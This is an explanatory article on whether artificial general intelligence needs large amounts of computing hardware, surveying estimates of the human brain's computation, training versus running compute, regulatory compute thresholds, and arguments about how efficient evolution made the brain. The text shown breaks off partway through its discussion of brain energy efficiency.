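# Is computing power necessary for artificial general intelligence, or can better algorithms replace hardware?

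## What it means for computing power to be necessary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much computing hardware such a system would need, and how much of that hardware better algorithms (the procedures a computer follows) could replace. In well-known early forecasts of AI, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil relied on the date when computers would match the brain's computing power. Critics answered that hardware is useless without the right software, which might be the harder part to develop. Carlsmith (2020) notes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, that both men knew of this objection and had replies to it. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "necessary", which covers several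 claims that can be true or false independently.

### Operations, speed and memory

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer holds in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs each second, so the two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. People often confuse them, partly because "FLOPs" can stand for either. A commenter on the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* gave an example. If you compare the total FLOP for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with the brain's estimated FLOP/s as if they were the same unit, the model seems to have used ten million times the brain's computation. By these figures, training actually used as much computation as the brain performs in ten million seconds, or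 around 100 days.

Arithmetic also requires memory to hold the numbers and enough memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which numbers move between memory and the processor. If either falls short, the arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith uses FLOP/s throughout but warns that it is often not the tightest constraint. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a whole brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every connection, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

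An everyday example is the GeForce RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card for gaming PCs. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists it with 32 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 1.79 terabytes per second and a peak speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s. At that bandwidth, the card can read its whole memory about 56 times a second, and it must perform nearly 60 operations on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second for the same card, about thirty times more, because that figure is for calculations with much less precise numbers, which the card can do faster.

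Large AI data centres are at the other end of the scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated the capacity of Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026 at about 760,000 H100s, which are NVIDIA chips that each perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is roughly 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s in total, equivalent to more than ten million gaming cards, though a like-for-like count would be lower because 8-bit numbers have low precision. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site it tracks, in November, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, compared with San Diego's average draw of about 800 megawatts.

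At peak speed, which real programs don't reach, the gaming card would need about 3,000 years to do the same 10^25 FLOP of work that Prometheus would do in under two hours.

### Running, training, discovering

Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished system at human speed. Training compute is the total FLOP used to adjust the system's internal numbers, against data or through practice, until it performs well. Discovery compute is the total FLOP used on experiments and failed attempts before anyone knows how to build such a system.

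Training a current AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10^10 it takes to label a picture. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played nearly five million games against itself in training. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that the largest models take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel) to train and only a few to run.

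The gap may not have to be this wide. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. He compares this with a figure of "several hundred million" for the same ratio in AI systems, and admits he has no great explanation for the difference.

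Discovery compute is harder to count, since it includes failed experiments that nobody published. Byrnes observes that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so he thinks a startup or university group could plausibly find the decisive method.

The claim that AGI needs computing power may mean only that it needs some computation. It may also mean that running AGI takes brain-scale compute, which is as much as the human brain is estimated to perform, most often between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Or it may mean that AGI needs hardware on the scale of today's largest training runs, which use tens of thousands of chips or more. What each version implies depends on the stage it refers to, such as training the system or running it.

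| AGI needs... | to run | to train | to discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| some computation | Yes, for any machine that turns inputs into outputs | Yes, if the system learns; a program written entirely by hand would skip this stage | Almost certainly, though theory on paper costs no FLOP |
| brain-scale compute | Open. The brain's amount is enough with the right software; less might do | Open. Twenty years at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Open. It depends on whether lessons from small systems carry over to large ones |
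| hardware on the scale of today's largest training runs | Unlikely, if AGI resembles current models, which run on a few GPUs | True of the current method, unproven for others | Open. Most experiments are small, but the decisive ones may not be |

Within a column, each claim is stronger than the one above it, so showing that training takes a giant data centre also shows that it takes some computation. A claim in one column implies much less about the others in its row. A team might run ten years of failed experiments on a huge cluster and then find a recipe that trains on a desktop. Or a mathematician might find the key idea with a pencil, but the idea might work only on 100,000 GPUs. The one real link, which Carlsmith mentions, is that training a system involves running it a great many times, so a system that takes a lot of computation to run tends to take a lot to train. The reverse doesn't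 hold, as ResNet-152 and its successors show.

### Necessary, sufficient, and the bottleneck of the moment

An amount of computing is necessary for a task if no possible program could do the task with less. Computer scientists have proved such minimums for some simple tasks. For example, a program must read every name in an unsorted list of a million to be certain that a particular name is missing. Nobody has proved that general intelligence requires more than a trivial amount of computing.

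An amount of computing power is sufficient for a task if some program, known or unknown, could do the task with it. Sufficiency is far easier to establish than necessity, because one working example is enough. For example, ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a photograph, so that amount is sufficient to match its accuracy. This example doesn't show whether a tenth of that would also be enough.

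When people in the field say that compute is what matters, they often mean only that more hardware would currently produce more progress than more ideas would. Willison (2024) reproduces a recollection by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because the field lacked ideas. After the GPT-3 paper showed that a model improved on a wide range of tasks simply by being larger, he would have known exactly what to do with one, and would then have asked for more. He adds that this holds for the time being and "possibly not forever". Compute can therefore be the practical bottleneck for years without being strictly necessary, and knowing what held back the field in 2011 or 2024 can't settle what AGI requires.

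The human brain is the one working example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. A sound estimate of the brain's computation tells us how much computing power is enough, but the true minimum may lie anywhere below that. Carlsmith illustrates this with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river and know of only one existing bridge there. If that bridge is brick, you can count its bricks; if it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, you may end up confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you wouldn't know whether 20,000 would also be enough, because you studied one bridge and derived no limits on bridge-building.

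An estimate of the brain's computing power may still indicate how much is necessary for some tasks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and also use most of its resources. If he is right, the brain's computing power is close to the minimum those tasks require. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

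The claim that a given amount of computing power is sufficient for AGI assumes that ordinary computers can in principle do what the brain does, that memory and bandwidth are adequate, and, most importantly, that somebody has the right software. Carlsmith therefore separates the question of what hardware could run such a system from what he calls findability, which is whether any realistic training process or engineering effort would produce one. A very small program for general intelligence might exist and never be found, so sufficient hardware does not by itself imply that AGI is near.

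### Where the bar sits

The answer also depends on what counts as AGI, a term whose meaning has shifted since it left the technical literature, as Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Byrnes uses a demanding standard, a system that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He thinks 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough to run such a system three years after the knowledge of how to build one has spread. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were given an easier test of human parity and estimated the computing power needed five years after the first demonstration. When Byrnes looked, their median estimate was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, three thousand times his figure.

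The easier test has the larger hardware estimate, and Byrnes offers a guess at the reason. A language model much like today's, only far larger, might pass the Metaculus test by brute force, whereas he is confident that von Neumann's kind of science requires new ideas, and a method built on those ideas could need much less computing power. Both estimates can be right because they needn't describe the same thing. A machine that matched von Neumann would presumably pass the easier test as well, so the *least* hardware for the easier test can't exceed the least hardware for the harder one. The Metaculus figure is better read as a forecast of what people will have built by a certain date. A harder test requires more hardware if the method stays the same, but a change of method can reverse the order.

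The strongest systems of late 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi, in *AI #195*, found roughly level on general capability indices. In November, an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem in mathematics. Whether these systems are AGI is still disputed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the earlier GPT-6 Astra AGI without giving a definition or test. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered a later claim of superintelligence by pointing out that no car yet drives itself in all conditions.

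### Forecast dates and the reach of regulation

Estimates of required compute affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about two years, so two people whose estimates of the training compute differ by a factor of a thousand will differ by nearly six years on when a single site could supply it.

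It also matters for regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The United States had a reporting rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but has since revoked it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that both rules attach duties only to training a model, not to running it. Some proposals for international agreements set lower thresholds and also count computing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists one that would license or monitor any cluster of 16 or more H100s, which is still far more computing power than a gaming PC has.

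Rules of this kind work as long as dangerous systems need big, visible computers. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use 6 × 10^23 FLOP over a twenty-year upbringing, about a sixteenth of the European threshold. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the usual range for the brain, the total would be about six times the threshold. Regulators can move the threshold, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission may do so without a full vote of Parliament. But Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, thinks the approach would probably become unworkable if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Even if training stayed expensive, Byrnes doubts that this would help for long, because he expects the trained models to leak sooner or later, and anyone with a copy needs only the hardware to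 run it.

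## How much computation the human brain performs

Neurons don't add or multiply floating-point numbers, so nobody can measure the brain's FLOP/s directly. Researchers instead estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform the same tasks as the brain, given the right program. The estimates Carlsmith surveyed range from about 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s, the highest being for a simulation that tracks individual molecules. They differ mostly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's biology a program would have to reproduce.

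*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of a longer study by Carlsmith, compares four ways of estimating how much computation the brain performs. In the functional method, you find a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scale up the computation it uses to the whole brain. In the mechanistic method, you count the signals that pass between brain cells and estimate the FLOP needed to model each one. The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics, and the communication method starts from how fast the brain moves information around.

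### Scaling up from the eye

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the functional method in the 1980s, starting from the retina, a thin layer of neural tissue in the eye. It takes in light through about 100 million receptor cells and sends its results to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres. Researchers understand the retina better than most of the brain because they know broadly what it does and can measure its inputs and outputs. Moravec assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations per second. By Carlsmith's account, he then scaled this up about 100,000 times to get an estimate of about 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

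Both steps are open to challenge. The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when something expected does not appear, and adapt to different lighting. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the retina's output, and Carlsmith estimates, with little confidence, that a network for the entire retina would use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. But this estimate is for one way of predicting what the cells do, and another way may need less computation.

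The scaling factor is also uncertain, ranging from 10^3 to 10^6 depending on whether you compare the retina with the brain by mass, volume, energy use, neurons or synapses (the connections between neurons). Scaling up Moravec's retina figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain, while scaling up the neural network figures gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience, so neither range deserves much weight.

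Carlsmith tried the same approach on the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes send. He compared it with EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. The program uses around 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the program would use around 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, but it does much more than label pictures. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that labelling takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's, and that matching human recognition would take 100 times the program's computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s. Dividing 10^12 by those shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

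Other assumptions gave him totals from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He calls the inputs "very made-up", but takes the results as weak evidence that 10^17 isn't much too low as an upper figure. A total far above that would require assuming that the program does only about a thousandth of the work done by 1% of the primary visual cortex, which is itself only part of the visual cortex.

### Counting signals between neurons

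Carlsmith puts the most weight on the mechanistic method. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre that branches to other neurons. At a synapse, where a branch meets another neuron, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. What happens inside a cell affects the rest of the brain only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduced those signals could leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

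The estimate is a multiplication of three numbers.

| | Synapses | Spikes per second at each synapse | FLOP per spike at a synapse | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| High end | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

Researchers estimate the number of synapses by multiplying the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, which most estimates put at 1,000 to 10,000. Nobody has a precise count, partly because synapses begin to decay soon after death and only an electron microscope can show them.

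Newer estimates differ most from older ones in the firing rate. Kurzweil assumed 200 spikes per second, and many others assumed around 100. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. He estimated the actual average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second. Recordings from live animals tend to give higher rates, but electrodes are more likely to pick up active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may hardly ever fire. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, which Carlsmith considers possible but unlikely, the top of the range would rise to 10^18.

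The third number, the FLOP needed for each spike at a synapse, is the most disputed. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, and in the simplest model a spike adds this weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one low-precision addition. Most of the estimates Carlsmith cites for the information in a synapse's strength fall between a fraction of a bit and about five bits, so he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

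At a real synapse, the effect of a spike builds up and fades over some 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to model this, plus at least 10 for learning. Two of the experts Carlsmith interviewed thought a model could summarise the build-up and fading with little computation or leave it out. Synapses also release their chemicals somewhat at random. Paul Christiano expected that imitating this randomness would take little computation, whereas the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain uses it in some more complicated way. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's allowance and leaves a margin for anything else, so it is based more on caution than on measurement.

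The calculation also includes no computation for synapses between incoming spikes. Some brain simulations update every synapse at each time step, often a thousand times a second. At that rate, one FLOP per update comes to 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand to ten thousand times more than one FLOP per spike. Carlsmith sees no need to count computation for idle synapses, but if he is wrong, his range is too low by several orders of magnitude.

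### Firing, learning and other signals

A full model must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, so this might seem a minor cost. But a synapse receives a spike only about once a second or less, while a model may have to check each neuron every millisecond, which roughly cancels the difference. Here is what four models would cost for 10^11 neurons:

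| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a simple unit common in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, a classic model of currents through the cell's membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |
| A deep neural network trained to imitate one detailed neuron model | 10^7 | 1 ms | about 10^21 |

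Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is already more detailed than necessary, and his impression is that many computational neuroscientists would agree. Simpler models have predicted the behavior of real neurons fairly well. For example, Song and colleagues (2007) used recorded inputs to predict, with about 95% accuracy, the spikes in part of a rat's hippocampus (a region involved in memory) during a memory task. But successful predictions are more likely to be published than failures. It is also hard to know how accurate a model must be, because nobody knows what most circuits in the brain are for.

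Learning requires additional computation because experience changes the strength of synapses. In a classic family of models, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the two neurons it joins, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. If the brain used something like gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks, learning would roughly double the brain's total computation. Some other changes are too rare to matter much. Over two weeks, for example, adult mice lose and regrow only about 3 to 5% of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit. Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike probably covers learning too, but he considers this one of the largest uncertainties in the method, since neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns.

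The brain also signals in slower, less precise ways, such as by releasing chemicals that drift through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a larger signalling molecule of this kind. Glial cells, which are about as numerous as neurons, may process some information too, though many of their responses take seconds. Electrical synapses are harder to discount because they pass current directly from one cell to another in a fraction of a millisecond. If a model had to update these connections every millisecond, they would account for most of the computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out of the total because the experts he spoke to treated them as secondary, though he admits that the limits of current measurement may have influenced that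 judgement.

### The case for a higher figure

The main reason to suspect that 10^17 is too low is that dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its signals, may do more computation than simple models assume. These models treat dendrites as passive wires, a view that Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, argued was out of date in a 2015 blog post. By 2013, a few laboratories had attached tiny clamps to dendrites and recorded spikes travelling along them. Such a spike may reach the cell body and make the neuron fire, or amplify the signals on neighbouring branches. Dettmers therefore compares a single neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of neural network widely used on images. Carlsmith quotes his estimate for the whole brain as about 10^21 FLOP/s. Dettmers regards this as a lower bound because he left out most of what proteins and genes do.

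Some of his numbers are doubtful. He gives the average firing rate as about 200 per second, far above what Lennie's energy figures allow. He also gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, or little more than 100 per neuron, although he lists averages of 5,000 or more. Still, his main point about dendrites doesn't depend on either number, and later measurements in live animals support it. Moore and colleagues (2017) found that dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use energy, so the dendritic ones presumably serve some purpose.

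The most striking evidence for a high figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron from its inputs. They needed a network with seven layers, which by Carlsmith's calculation uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons this way would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or between two million and two hundred million FLOP for each spike at a synapse. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

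The larger number may be too high for several reasons. Beniaguev and colleagues treated their network as an upper bound and thought a much smaller one might be enough. They were also predicting the neuron's voltage and the timing of every spike to the millisecond, which may be more detail than the brain uses. And something can be hard to predict without being good at computing, such as a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't be used as one. The team proposed testing the neuron directly by training a living one to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do this.

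Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the study and now runs Anthropic, gave a general argument that dendrites can't add very much computation. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one more complicated operation that takes 10 FLOP uses 1,010 FLOP in total. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies a 10-FLOP operation before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Dendrites form a tree, so they can't have more branching points than inputs, and even the most elaborate tree would raise the total only about elevenfold.

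Modeling dendrites adds little computation if the model already processes all 1,000 of a neuron's inputs at every step. But Carlsmith's low estimate counts only the spikes that arrive, and a neuron with 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives an average of one spike per millisecond. If the model also had to recompute 100 dendritic branches every millisecond, the computation could easily increase a hundredfold. Christiano suggested that a program could avoid much of this increase by letting inputs accumulate for a while and then calculating the resulting spikes together. The computation needed for dendrites therefore depends on how often a model has to update them as well as on how complicated they are.

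### The case for a lower figure

A mechanistic estimate can also be far too high. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, an NVIDIA chip that has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. Describing the brain neuron by neuron may similarly overstate how much computation it performs. Experimenters have found that activity in small networks of several thousand neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions, which suggests that many neurons carry the same information.

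Steven Byrnes builds on this point in a December 2025 update to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he describes a programmer's attempt to imitate the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, perfectly in software. The console ran at about 3 megahertz, yet the programmer struggled to get the imitation up to full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Less accurate imitations had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, though they generally needed patches for particular games. Giving up perfect accuracy had reduced the clock speed needed by a factor of more than 100.

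Byrnes reduces Carlsmith's estimate in three steps. He puts the number of spikes arriving at synapses at no more than 10^14 per second, where Carlsmith allows 10^15. He allows one FLOP for each spike, partly because he finds it plausible that dendrites mostly perform simple logic, such as ANDs and ORs, which would take much less computation than a FLOP. These two reductions bring the top of the range down to 10^14 FLOP/s. He would then divide by perhaps 100, arguing that programmers who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip without simulating neurons. He says he has no justification for that number. His claim that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough doesn't depend on this third reduction, which therefore serves as a safety margin.

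Carlsmith does need someone to understand the brain's method, and nobody does yet. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but at the time of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle. Without a working simulation of even a simple nervous system, researchers can't check which details are safe to leave out, so both the lower and the higher estimates remain untested.

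### The most that 20 watts allows

The limit method avoids biological detail altogether. According to Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, equal to kT ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

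20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

The researcher Anders Sandberg got 1.6 × 10^22 from the same principle because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which matches what the formula gives with a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one. The difference hardly matters at this level of precision.

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If each erased eight, the figure would be about 10^21, and if the computer multiplied numbers the way current chips do, it would be about 10^19.

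These figures make the highest estimates look doubtful, though they don't strictly cap the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. In theory, a machine can carry out any computation while erasing very few bits, and the brain may not work like a digital chip at all. But at 10^21 FLOP/s, the brain would be doing the equivalent of 8-bit arithmetic at the physical limit of energy efficiency, and there are signs that it operates far from that limit. Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy. Dividing 7 × 10^21 by those factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second. A bit isn't a FLOP, so the match with the mechanistic range may be partly luck, but the result doesn't support 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the Landauer figure, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

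### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

Large computers often spend their time waiting for data to arrive, and the brain, which devotes much of its resources to communication, may face the same bottleneck. Grace (2015) therefore compared the two by traversed edges per second (TEPS) in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*. In this test, a computer builds a large network of points joined by lines, called edges, and searches through it. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. For the brain, Grace counted each spike crossing a synapse as one edge. She multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gave between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The Sequoia supercomputer held the record at the time, with 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. By this measure, the brain was roughly one to thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer of 2015.

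That comparison is a useful check because it doesn't involve FLOP. But it isn't independent of Carlsmith's estimate. Both use the number of spikes at synapses, with nearly the same values, so an error in the firing rate would distort both.

Grace's group, AI Impacts, also converted the result into FLOP/s. It found that eight top supercomputers had a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, which puts the brain at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This amounts to over 500 FLOP for every spike at a synapse. But the ratio reflects how engineers balance arithmetic against communication in supercomputers, and the balance in the brain may be very different. Christiano made a rougher comparison with a single chip, the V100. He judged that the brain moves information no faster than the chip does, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The two conversions differ by a factor of at least 100,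 and Carlsmith did not vet either of them.

### The brain next to current hardware

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. These are the personal judgements of someone trained in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures. His bridge analogy also implies that none of the four methods finds the minimum computation needed.

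Because he expects 8-bit arithmetic to be precise enough, the 8-bit speed of a current chip is a fair comparison. For the H100, that is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at peak. Counting only arithmetic, one such chip and Meta's Prometheus data centre compare with the brain like this:

| If the brain's work takes... | H100s needed for one brain | Brains that Prometheus could match |
|---|---|---|
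| 10^13 FLOP/s, the mechanistic low end | 1/200 | 150 million |
| 10^14 FLOP/s, which Byrnes thinks more than enough | 1/20 | 15 million |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks probably enough | 1/2 | 1.5 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s, the mechanistic high end | 50 | 15,000 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s, close to Dettmers's total | 500,000 | 1 or 2 |

A single site can now reach even the highest of these figures. Computers reached the mechanistic range earlier. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, could already perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If the mechanistic range is right, Fugaku could do enough raw arithmetic for a machine as capable as a person. Memory is a separate constraint. Storing just one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 100 terabytes, about three thousand times what a GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card holds, although that card's 10^14 FLOP/s would be enough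 by Byrnes's estimate.

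## What evolution's record as a designer shows

The brain may use much more computation than general intelligence requires, depending partly on how good a designer evolution is. If natural selection left the brain close to the best possible design, a machine would need something like brain-scale compute, but a better program could run on much less if the brain is wasteful.

Evolution also provides a second benchmark, easily confused with the brain's efficiency, which is an estimate of how much computation it would take to replay the search that produced the brain. That search took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error in an enormous number of animals. The estimate bears on discovery compute, whereas the brain's efficiency bears on running compute. A very inefficient search can still find an excellent design, just as a thief who tries every combination on a safe eventually finds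 the right one.

### Why the brain might be wasteful

The argument that evolution wasted computation rests on three premises about natural selection. It works by small local changes, none of which can do the animal much harm. It selected animals for leaving offspring, not for skill in science or engineering. And it had to build with living cells, which are slow and noisy compared with transistors. A process with these limits would probably produce brains that use far more computation than necessary.

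Evolution can get stuck because it changes designs only in small steps. If every slight change to a design makes it worse, selection keeps the design, even when a very different one would work far better. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a human engineer could notice this problem and get around it. They also suggest that the first kind of nervous system to appear may have filled the available niches, preventing a kind with more potential from becoming established.

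But small steps are good at refining details, and evolution had time for a great many of them. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, mostly rejects the view that the brain therefore contains a lot of finely tuned machinery that programmers will struggle to match. People who hold this view compare evolution to a learning algorithm trained on millions of lifetimes instead of one. Byrnes thinks some tuning underlies human intelligence, in the brain's layout and in settings such as how fast it learns, but probably no more than a small team could work out by trial and error. Evolution's small steps are therefore a reason to expect waste in the brain's basic plan, but they don't indicate how much.

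Chess is the best evidence that selection for reproduction left people inefficient at other things. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by Christiano that a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain" can play chess much better than a human. Byrnes checked this roughly and thinks a superhuman chess network needs fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. People had thought chess used all of a player's intelligence. Christiano found it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would be far better at science than humans.

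An AGI has to do more than play chess, though, and you can't adapt a chess program to practise law. The comparison shows that the brain uses far more computation than necessary on one task our ancestors never faced, but a general learner might need that extra computation on every task to be able to learn them all. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* also questions how much specialisation would help. It accepts that some changes to the brain would make people better programmers, but argues that AI systems have improved more from being scaled up, and that the main design difference between human brains and those of other primates is probably size.

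One commenter on a forum post about the brain's efficiency argued that the ordinary brain can't be near its limit, because John von Neumann was orders of magnitude more productive than most people on about the same energy. The post's author denied that von Neumann's advantage was so large. Productivity in mathematics is also a poor measure of computation, since a slightly better method can determine whether someone proves a theorem.

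### The brain's energy bill

The premise about cells has produced the most detailed argument. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an invented conversation with Moravec and others, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) compares the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use to carry energy. He says the enzyme may be close to 100% thermodynamically efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Between spikes, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain's computation uses about half a million times the minimum energy for its temperature, which makes it about 1/500,000 as efficient as the enzyme.

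Yudkowsky extends the argument to software. Neurons are much older than whatever gives people general intelligence, so evolution has had even less time to improve that software. He is confident that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient.

His figure for energy, half a million times the minimum, is plausible if the minimum is the one set by Landauer's principle. Laughlin's team estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times that minimum. Physicists have made similar judgements. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects the machinery that carries a single bit along a nerve fibre to be very far from the theoretical limit, although he regards some other biological processes as very efficient. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel gives the example of the signal to kick your leg. The nerves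 use far more energy than the few bits in the message require, apparently because a large system with many moving parts needs redundancy.

Jacob Cannell reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong post. He argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical energy limit for a computer of its size. Landauer's minimum energy is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, but by Cannell's account it applies only to a switch that gives the wrong answer half the time. A switch that errs once in a hundred times needs about 0.1 electronvolts, and a very reliable one needs about 1.

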